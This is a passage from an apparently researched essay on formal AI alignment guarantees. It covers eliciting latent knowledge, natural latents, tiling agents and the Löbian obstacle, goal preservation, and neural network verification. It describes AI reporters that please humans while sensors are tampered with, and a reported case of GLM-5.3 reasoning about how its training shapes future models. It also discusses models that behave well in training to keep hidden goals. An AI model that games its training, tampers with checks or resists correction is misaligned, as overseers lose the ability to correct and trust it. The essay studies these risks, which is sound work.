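In reply to Wentworth, Demski thought the AI should start from the person's prior as well as their utility function, instead of using a general rule, imposed by researchers, for matching one model to another. Kosoy's definition of alignment similarly uses the user's own beliefs. For cases like ghosts, Demski thought the AI should learn how people would, on reflection, want to revise their concepts. This seems to describe the right answer well, but the AI would still have to identify the person's prior and their standards for revising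 it, which is no easier than identifying their values.

### Asking an AI what it knows

An AI's world-model may already contain the fact its designers need, but in a form they cannot read. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search chooses the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. But the video can also look perfect because the AI has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera, as the water controller did with its flow sensor.

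The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for simple cases where they can tell what happened, and they would have to hope that the reporter kept answering truthfully in harder ones.

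At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so training on correct labels does not favour either one. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces people's mistakes. Either reporter could serve as the feature identification F in the schema, and the theorem would still be true, but with the human simulator the AI would maximise the appearance of a safe diamond.

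The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to a proposal to use pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward if its answers depended on some irrelevant hidden difference, such as the voltage on a wire.

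In 2021 Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. In 2026 Anthropic still listed the problem among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. Christiano returned to run ARC that year. He writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC now hopes to explain how networks work, which might reveal, for instance, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

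### Do different learners form the same concepts?

These problems would be much easier if any good model of the world had to contain the concepts people use. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem of this kind. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have different models of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Both models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂ together.
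2. In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the values of that model's latent variables are known.
3. Alice's latent variable can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's, so his concepts can be translated into hers. Roughly, Bob's latent variables have to contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, which includes Alice's variable.

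The third condition is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every model Bob might have. X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable. To guarantee a translation in that case, Alice needs a variable that X₁ determines. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine her variable too.

For example, measuring any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives the temperature of the whole. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about a distant one. So an agent that explains how the chunks are related must represent the temperature in some form.

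The theorem still works when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. Either batch is usually enough to tell which side came up more often in the other, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

They also work with a looser kind of natural latent, where someone who knows one part of the world can learn little more about the latent variable from the other part. In August 2025 they published a proof that whenever a looser one exists, a strict one exists too, with a comparable error. They later added a note that one step was invalid and that a new proof had followed a year later. The new proof is machine-checked. Its first version allowed the error to grow by a factor of 1,771. That factor is now 96, so an error of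 0.01 bits could still become almost a whole bit.

These theorems help less with the vault than with the gas. A strict natural latent is a function of each part alone. If the two parts are the pictures from two cameras, no natural latent can distinguish a safe diamond from two well-hacked cameras. The parts could instead be two pieces of the diamond, but then people and the AI would have to make the same predictions about those pieces, and an AI that knows more than people often won't. Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) notes that real models learn from slightly different data, so a useful theorem has to tolerate differences in what they compute.

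Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for many concepts at once. Demski explains it in *Condensation* with an information desk whose clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of a visitor's questions. The best library of notebooks keeps these piles small, so it puts knowledge that several questions share, such as differential equations, in a notebook of its own. Eisenstat proved that two libraries for the same questions must have roughly matching contents if both are close to a theoretical ideal. Sometimes no library comes close to that ideal, and the theory leaves out how much computation is needed.

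Eisenstat acknowledges in *Research directions in condensation* that the conditions for one-to-one matching are too strict for many interesting cases. In a picture of a tree, for example, the concepts for the tree and its branches may be too close in scale to meet them. Each concept in one model might then correspond to a small group of concepts in the other.

Diverse data can also help. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that hidden concepts can be identified if the classes in the data are diverse enough, without assuming a particular kind of concept. For the vault, this suggests that the data would have to include cases where what the camera shows doesn't match whether the diamond is there.

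Experiments on trained networks give some support to the idea of shared concepts. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that the agreement is mainly about which items are close neighbours, and less about the distances between them. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that four studies with different criteria reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. Most of this work also concerns pictures and text, whereas a search needs models that predict the results of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension to such models as largely unexplored.

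There is reasonable evidence that people and networks will share many everyday concepts, but agreement about which things are similar is a weak basis for a guarantee. Two networks could group pictures in exactly the same way and still both put a picture of a real diamond next to a picture of a fake one.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Even if designers could refer reliably to anything in the world, they would still have to decide what to refer to. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's extrapolated volition is to get box B, which he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

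Yudkowsky proposed that programmers specify only a procedure for working out people's wishes, rather than a list of values. The procedure could rewrite or replace itself if the result required it. A list would preserve its writers' mistakes, and a short one would leave out most of what they care about. He gives the example of an AI trained to make humans smile that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

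The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, an AI early in its development would call a programmer or shut itself down.

A theorem could in principle state that an AI maximises whatever this procedure returns. But Yudkowsky described the quantities involved as ad hoc and gave no algorithm, so the procedure cannot yet serve as U in the schema. He also warned that someone could give this procedure's name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. The procedure would also make feature identification harder, because the AI would have to find people and their wishes in its world-model, not just carbon atoms.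 One proposal, from Kosoy, is to look for the computations in a user's brain.

This is why he wanted the AI to check the criterion against what the programmers meant, the step for which he suggested a figure of 90%. He called the link between human intention and human design "weak, untechnical, and unverifiable". He also wanted the AI to use the same method to check that the checking process was what the programmers had intended.

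Nobody has formally stated the programmers' intention, so the 90% couldn't be proved and would have to be estimated from evidence about people. An AI could estimate this well, but the programmers would need to know that it was answering the right question. Like the human simulator, it might report that the criterion matches their intention whenever they would be convinced of the match.

### Smaller goals

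An AI with a limited task may not need a theory of human wishes. In short definitions on Arbital, Yudkowsky describes an AI asked to paint one car pink. Under "mild optimization", it paints the car without going on to cover the universe in pink cars. Under "low impact", it changes as little else as possible. The AI's goal has to refer to the car, the colour and a limit on side effects.

Christiano and colleagues go further, suggesting that honest answers to narrow, factual questions, such as whether a camera shows what is really in the room, may be enough to define an acceptable utility function even for a very powerful AI. This would avoid most of the philosophy in coherent extrapolated volition, but it would still require a direct translator, since an AI could satisfy "the car is pink" by tampering with the camera.

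The limit on side effects is probably the hardest part. Moving a chair changes the position of far more atoms than cutting a brake cable, so a rule that counted atoms would penalise the wrong action. A better rule has to specify which changes matter, and that brings some human values back into the criterion. Arbital lists low impact as an open problem. Still, designers would need only enough of those values to recognise serious damage, which seems a much more realistic aim for a first system than a full account of what people would want if they were wiser.

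### What would settle the question

Researchers could make progress in a simulated world, where they know the true state. They could train a predictor on camera images, choose a method for finding the diamond in its world-model, and then stage thefts that leave every image unchanged. If the predictor represents the thefts, a method that tracks the diamond should detect them, while one that tracks appearances should not. They could then retrain the predictor on a finer version of the simulated physics and see whether the same method still finds the diamond.

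A method would have good evidence behind it if it succeeded on many thefts and changes of physics that its designers had not anticipated. Also having a theorem that explains the success would be better still, provided researchers could check its conditions in the trained predictor and the errors were small enough for the theorem to be useful. An internal guarantee that used the method would then be about diamonds. If every method eventually tracked what the camera shows instead, the guarantee would cover only appearances. No experiment can decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon when making diamonds, so the designers will have to decide such cases themselves or choose someone else to decide them.

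## Does the property survive when the system changes itself?

A method that finds the diamond in an AI's world-model is of little use if the AI later replaces itself with a program that no longer looks for diamonds. The preservation clause forbids this, and Yudkowsky wanted the AI to prove that each new version satisfies the clause before switching to it. The AI therefore has to prove something about a program that also proves things, possibly better than the AI does.

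In this section, the parent is the program that considers a change, and the offspring is the resulting program, whether the parent rewrites its own code or builds a separate machine.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an AI of this kind in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal theory can express statements about its own proofs.

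The machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. The search works from axioms describing the computer, the machine's own code, its utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that making a particular change now gives higher expected utility than continuing with its present code. Continuing includes searching for other rewrites, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better one has lower expected utility. If the axioms are true, every rewrite is therefore the best choice available to the machine at the time. The machine can rewrite any of its code this way, including the proof search.

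Suppose the water controller takes an hour to choose between releasing and holding, and finds a new version of its program that always makes the same choice in a minute. The proof is fairly easy, because the controller only has to show that the two programs agree. The proof is much harder if the new version is meant to find good actions that the old one would have missed. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove is an improvement, and Löb's theorem suggests that this rule would exclude many of the improvements worth having.

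### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property tiles if an agent that has it has no motive to change it, so the same pattern repeats from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. Their agent takes an action only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action achieves its goal. It is considering whether to build an offspring that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The parent would reason as follows:

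1. The offspring's code lets it take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. If T proves that an action achieves the goal, then the action does achieve it.
3. So whatever the offspring does will achieve the goal.

The parent can establish the first step by reading the code. The second step assumes that T's theorems are true, much as people do when they trust a theorem in a textbook. But the parent also reasons from T, and T generally cannot prove that its own theorems are true.

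Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, applies to any consistent theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic. It states that T proves "□φ → φ" only if T already proves φ, where □φ means "T proves φ". The same theorem led the proof-searching agent to take $5 instead of $10.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Gödel's methods let us construct ψ so that T proves ψ equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Now suppose T proves □φ → φ.

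- If T proved ψ, it would also prove the equivalent sentence, "if T proves ψ, then φ". It would prove "T proves ψ" as well, because checking a given proof is mechanical. From these two, T would prove φ.
- T can follow that argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Together with the supposition, this gives □ψ → φ.
- But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ. It can therefore prove □ψ, and from that φ.

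If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent T can never prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". For the water controller, φ might be "releasing water at noon tomorrow will not flood the street". Unless the parent can already prove φ, it cannot show that the offspring's proof of φ would be trustworthy. The parent would therefore have to do all of the offspring's reasoning in advance, for every action the offspring might take.

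### Weaker offspring

The parent can approve an offspring that reasons from weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent using T₃ can prove that an offspring using T₂ will act well. That offspring can approve one using T₁, which can approve one using T₀, where the chain ends.

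A designer who expects a billion rewrites could start with the billionth theory, which takes hardly longer to define than the third. But each generation would be logically weaker than the one before, although the rewrites are meant to make the AI more capable. The last generation would also have to reject an exact copy of itself. The preservation clause sets no limit on the number of generations, so no agent in this chain satisfies it forever.

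Benja Fallenstein found a method called parametric polymorphism, discussed by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, that lets parent and offspring use the same axioms. The theory includes a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. If the theory proves a statement about κ, and κ is above zero, the agent may conclude that the statement is true of κ − 1.

Suppose the agent acts only after proving that no flood will occur for κ steps. The parent knows that its offspring will follow the same rule, so it can conclude that no flood will occur for κ − 1 steps after the handover. It checks its own step directly, which makes κ steps in all, and the offspring can repeat the argument for its own successor. Löb's theorem does not block this argument, because a proof about κ never lets the agent conclude the same thing about κ. An outside observer can then substitute any number for κ.

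This works for goals whose failure would happen at a definite step, such as avoiding floods. It is less suitable for a goal like refilling the reservoir eventually, because a delay never counts as failure at any particular time. *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that an agent that trusts its successors too freely can put a task off for ever, because each version proves that a later one will do it. Both methods also require the agent to prove that it will reach its goal, which is rarely possible in an uncertain world. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called their own extension to probabilities "very crude".

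### Trusting what you cannot predict

Under what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, a useful result has to allow for a parent that cannot predict its offspring's actions in detail and must rely on the offspring's general properties. The principle excludes solutions in which the parent avoids the problem by working out in advance everything the offspring will do. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought that authors could not write convincing characters much more intelligent than themselves. Deep Blue's programmers were in the parent's position when they trusted the program to look for winning moves that they could not have found.

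*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) applies the same idea to people. In the paper's terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. For a person trusting an AI, the question is whether people have good reason to rely on the AI's decisions. For an AI trusting a person, the question is whether the AI will let people change it or shut it down.

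Demski and colleagues also give up proof as the standard for action. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski and colleagues try to show this for agents that maximise expected utility, and they describe their results as mathematical sketches.

### An agent with no use for commitments

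Many decision rules fail to tile even without the Löbian obstacle. In a standard example, Omega, which predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

An agent disposed to pay gains an average of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory would refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that would pay.

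Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. The agent uses its original probabilities to choose the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. It pays the $10, so it has nothing to gain from a commitment. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses a response to one observation at a time, while UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once.

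Demski and colleagues first prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself. They assume that the environment is fair, meaning that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. In a fair environment, an agent can lose utility for walking east, but not for being written in C++. For every policy that includes a rewrite, another policy produces the same behaviour without one, and so yields the same utility.

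The proof takes only a few lines. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision in advance, so no version of the agent has to trust another. They also think nobody could build a powerful agent this way. The fairness assumption is also restrictive, because it leaves out the usual reason for rewriting a program, which is to make it run faster or use fewer resources.

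### Coordinating with yourself

UDT 1.0 comes closer to satisfying the Vingean principle, because it makes each decision without knowing what it will do elsewhere. But it can then fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that chooses twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and whose memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

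Suppose the agent gives probability q to pressing red on the other occasion. Pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars, so the agent presses red whenever q is above two-thirds. Such an agent would choose to press green and rewrite itself to press green again, because that would earn it $10.

A second theorem rules out such cases by assumption. It assumes that if some complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent as the action it would have taken. Given this and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues consider this theorem better than the first but still unsatisfying. The agent trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it regards its own decisions as good, so the theorem does not explain how an agent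 could come to trust itself.

Their third theorem replaces this with five narrower assumptions:

1. A rewrite fixes exactly one other decision and cannot force further rewrites.
2. Making the rewrite is worth the same as acting identically in public and having the other decision turn out that way.
3. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not what it will choose.
4. The best choice in the other decision stays the best when the agent also takes its present decision into account.
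5. The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the other decision to its later self as by fixing the best choice it can identify now.

Under these assumptions, the agent can conclude that it should trust its later self. Dictating the other decision can't be worth more than the best possible choice there. By the fifth assumption, the agent expects its later self to do that well, so it has no reason to interfere.

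This is the first of the three results in which the agent reasons about its own decision procedure without knowing its decisions. However, the result depends mostly on the fifth assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to hold probabilities about its own probabilities, and the existing framework for doing this consistently is not computationally feasible. Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe and hope to relax them, but they expect some to remain for agents that learn, because an agent that changes itself permanently never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences.

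All three theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to rewrite itself. If rewriting and not rewriting have equal value, the agent may do either. They could have equal value when the rewrite deletes the preservation clause but leaves the agent's present behaviour unchanged. Yudkowsky's theorem would have to rule out such a rewrite.

### Beliefs that start out arbitrary

An updateless agent acts on its original probabilities. This is a problem for an agent with limited time to think, because at the start it has worked out few of the consequences of what it knows. Demski and colleagues would model such an agent with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. They note that the early probabilities can be almost anything, so the agent would be committed to acting on guesses.

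Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it has learned unless an earlier commitment gives it a reason not to. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and Omega tosses it several times in front of the agent before asking for the $10. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should pay unless it estimates the chance of heads at more than 10/11. If Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. They would like the agent to treat its mathematical discoveries the same way. They suggest extra conditions on logical induction that might achieve this, but the tiling theorem that would follow is still a conjecture.

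The working note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* attempts a different repair. It is unsigned and undated, though it cites a manuscript from September 2025. It appears on the website of Ed, a PhD student in mathematics whose listed projects include a paper on "cyclic ablation". Kapelko (2025) describes a matching experiment on a small language model in *Cyclic Ablation*, so the note's author is probably Eduard Kapelko.

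The note first weakens the fifth assumption by allowing the agent's later choice to fall short of the best by up to ε. The agent then values a rewrite at most ε more than staying unchanged. The error does not grow, because the proof uses the assumption only once. The note then gives the agent a learning rule under which this error and those in the other steps, averaged over all rounds, shrink to zero.

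An average error that approaches zero is a weaker guarantee than it may sound, because it allows the agent to keep making mistakes forever. An agent that made a full-sized mistake in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would meet it, with only 20 mistakes in the first million rounds. If a mistaken rewrite is permanent, a low average does not protect the agent from the first one.

The main version of the result also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in the other. In the note's example of why this matters, one action scores 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent chooses in the other situation, and the alternative scores 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better in both cases. But if the agent believes that the first action goes with the bad case and the alternative with the good one, it values them at 0.2 and 0.8 and picks the wrong one.

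The note offers two ways to drop this assumption. One is to accept that the agent may settle on a policy that is not the best overall. The other is for the agent to commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. It never has to try an irreversible rewrite, because under the fairness assumption it can learn a rewrite's value from ordinary actions with the same outward effects. But some ordinary actions are irreversible too, so in an environment with traps this agent would eventually enter all of them. Kosoy's agent delegates unfamiliar actions to an advisor for this reason.

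Two limits from Demski and colleagues remain, since a rewrite still changes only one decision and the offspring still shares its parent's learning system. A more capable successor would presumably have its own learning system, and the note lists that case as an open question.

### Which agents want to keep their goals

The tiling theorems assume a fixed utility function and concern whether the agent will interfere with its own decisions. Everitt and colleagues studied changes to the utility function itself. They assumed an agent that plans perfectly and showed that its attitude to a new utility function depends on how it values the future.

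Suppose the water controller could install a utility function that gives 100 points a day whatever happens. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it expects 100 points a day and makes the change. An "ignorant" agent is indifferent, as it was to the update that opens the valve every hour. A "realistic" agent foresees the floods, scores them with its present utility function, and refuses the change. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by its present goals.

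This makes Gandhi's refusal of the pill precise and gives designers something definite to build. It does not cover wrong predictions about a rewrite. It also does not cover small shortfalls, which Tětek and colleagues found can grow into large losses.

An agent can also keep its goal but lose the ability to pursue it. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang et al., 2025) describes this danger. Suppose the controller has 100 days of records and looks for a rule that predicts when pipes will crack. If a rule with two adjustable numbers fits all 100 days, it probably reflects a real pattern. A set of rules flexible enough to fit any 100 days would have fitted random records just as well, so its fit is no evidence that it will predict future cracks. Yet each increase in flexibility improves the fit, so an agent that judges changes by measured performance will keep making its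 rules more flexible.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps guarantees of reliable learning that hold for any data source if and only if the flexibility of every model it could adopt stays under one fixed limit. Without such a limit, changes that look rational can make a learnable task unlearnable. They suggest accepting a change only if it improves performance and keeps flexibility under a cap.

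A system may still learn well after losing the guarantee, since large neural networks can memorise random data and still often predict well. But the result shows a gap in the preservation clause. A controller could keep the same utility function through a thousand versions, each choosing the best action given its beliefs, while those beliefs became worthless. To prevent this, the clause would have to preserve the system's ability to learn as well as its goal.

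### A model that thinks about its training

Until recently, the idea that an AI would try to protect its goals rested almost entirely on theory and on experiments designed to bring out that behaviour. Højmark and Newman (2026) came across the behaviour by accident at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They were reading transcripts from its standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3, and they report what they found in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*.

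The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs, so its current actions could shape later models. In some cases it considered that a misaligned action might be reinforced and so become more likely. In others it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future when choosing what to do. Nobody had prompted this, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of an earlier habit, acquired during reinforcement learning, of reasoning at length about how to earn reward.

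This resembles Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which predicts how a change will affect its successor and evaluates the result by its current values. It is therefore evidence that a trained model can have something like a motive to preserve its goals, even if nobody designed it to have one.

A guarantee would need much more, because GLM-5.3 reasons this way only occasionally and the preservation clause has to hold every time. Its written reasoning may also differ from the computation that selects its actions, as in Google's training run. And a motive to preserve goals doesn't help if the goals are bad. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve misaligned ones. A model could behave well during training to keep its real goals from being changed, and pursue them afterwards.

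The model also does not control what training does to it. In Kapelko's experiment, an automated procedure repeatedly removed the internal features of DistilGPT-2 most associated with producing false statements, then trained the model on only false statements. The behaviour came back within a few rounds of training each time and showed no lasting decline over ten cycles. This is unsurprising given the training data, and the experiment had no comparison in which random features were removed. But it is a simple case of a property that held after one change and not after the next. A clause that covers only the changes an AI chooses for itself would not cover retraining by its developers.

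### What would settle the question

The most useful advance would be a tiling theorem for an offspring that is more capable than its parent and has its own learning system. The theorem would have to cover a parent that has limited computing power and cannot know how good the offspring's choices will be. It would also have to allow rewrites that change many decisions at once, including how the agent searches and learns, and show that the agent keeps the property, not just that it has no reason to give it up. A proof checker could confirm the argument, and researchers could then judge whether its assumptions fit any system someone might build.

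Researchers could test those assumptions on small agents that can edit their own code. Some of the available edits should raise the agent's score but remove the preservation clause, and others should leave its behaviour unchanged at first but allow its goal to drift later. If agents that met the theorem's conditions refused both kinds of edit over many generations, the assumptions would look realistic.

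If every such theorem required a parent that can evaluate its successor's choices as well as the successor can, the clause could be proved only for successors no more capable than their parents. Designers would then have to keep part of the system fixed, such as a checker the AI cannot alter, and the guarantee would cover only what that part can check.

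## Can the property be proved of a trained neural network?

The preservation clause is useful only if the first version of the AI already has the property. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write that version with the proof in mind, but companies now train large neural networks instead. The code that runs such a network is short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The network's behavior depends on its weights, which come from training and not from a programmer.

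A trained network is a fixed, finite program, so theorems about it exist. The difficulty is finding a useful one with a proof short enough for a computer to check.

### Bounds on outputs

An annual competition has compared tools for verifying neural networks since 2020. A user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The tool tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, or to find an input that violates it. For an image classifier, the set might contain every picture that differs only slightly from a photo of a stop sign, and the condition might be that the network labels them all "stop sign".

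Many of the tools use bound propagation, which calculates limits on each neuron's value from limits on the neurons before it. Suppose a tiny network controls a valve. Its input x is the difference between the water level and the target level, and lies between −1 and 1. The network has two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and opens the valve by y = h₁ + h₂. An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

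The simplest method keeps only a range for each neuron. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, but this bound is too weak to prove the property. Ranges alone don't capture that the two neurons are never active together. A better method bounds each neuron from above by a straight line. When x is between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1 for every x, so y is at most 1, which proves the property.

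Straight lines are rarely this exact in a larger network. If they leave a gap, the tool can split the problem into cases, such as x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. In each of these, one neuron is off and the network reduces to a simple formula. But if 50 neurons need splitting, there may be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes 30 sets covering 553 networks. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The organisers set 18 problems about it and allowed an average of 20 minutes for each. The tools attempted these problems, but the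 network's inclusion doesn't show that they proved anything about it.

Parameter counts can also mislead, because a network with few inputs is often easier to verify. One set included networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Another had two image classifiers that use transformers, the architecture behind language models, with at most 76,000 parameters each, compared with trillions in the largest language models.

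The competition also checks positive results less strictly than Lean checks a proof. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the organisers usually find out only when another tool produces a counterexample. Rounding is another problem, because many tools reason about exact numbers while computers run networks with rounded ones. Under the old rules, the organisers could have accepted both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it, so they tightened the rules for 2026.

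### From outputs to aims

A condition on outputs cannot express what a network is trying to do. In the machine with two buttons, the planner and the reflex both press the button under the lit lamp, so a theorem that the system presses that button would be true of both and could not distinguish them.

The competition's new specification language can describe several networks at once. An engineer could use it to require that a retrained network's outputs stay close to the old network's on a given set of inputs. This requirement resembles the preservation clause, but it preserves behaviour on those inputs rather than an aim.

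Researchers could get closer by treating a probe of the network's activations as an extra output. A tool might then prove that, for every input in some set, the network presses the left button whenever the probe indicates that the left button pays. This theorem would connect an internal state with an action, as a definition of trying should. But researchers would need separate evidence that the probe detects a belief about coins, not just which lamp is lit.

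### Proofs that use an explanation

Most verification tools use a network's architecture but not the method it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding that method makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, with about 8,300 parameters each, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers aimed to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

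The networks turned out to use a simple method. They give each number a weight, which is about 3.4 times larger for each step up in size, and then copy the number with the most weight. If the input is 10, 20, 30 and 40, almost all the weight goes to 40.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. Each combines a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights with a general argument that the true accuracy is never lower. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

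| Proof | What it uses | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | Nothing about how the network works | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the greater weight on larger numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and lowers the limit by less than five percentage points. It is this short because the network takes a weighted average of what it reads, so the program has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter still, but it lowers the limit by another 25 points. For several kinds of short proof, the limit was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better.

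The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is small errors with no apparent pattern. An explanation simplifies the network, and the proof must allow for the resulting errors combining in the worst possible way. If 100 parts each contribute an error of 1, the worst total is 100, although errors with random signs would typically add up to about 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately in a single-layer network, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the theorem useless.

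*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) names two later papers that use the method, and describes it as a way to evaluate any causal explanation of how a network works. A good explanation should give a tight limit and a short proof. These theorems are still about performance. Gross and colleagues' template works with any formally defined score, so it could also cover what a network is trying to do, but someone would first have to write a formula that finds beliefs and options in the weights.

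### Estimates that can be revised

Gross and colleagues suggested that future work might assume typical errors instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their study, is developing this idea. It wants to calculate formal estimates from a network's weights and revise them whenever someone finds structure that the calculation missed. ARC now usually calls these mechanistic estimates, though their original name was heuristic arguments.

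The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an AI's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see a catastrophe, but they could measure the three conditions separately with about three million.

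If someone discovers that the second condition always holds when the first does, the estimate rises by a factor of a million, to 10⁻¹². A theorem cannot change like this, because its proof would have to establish that the conditions are independent before using that fact.

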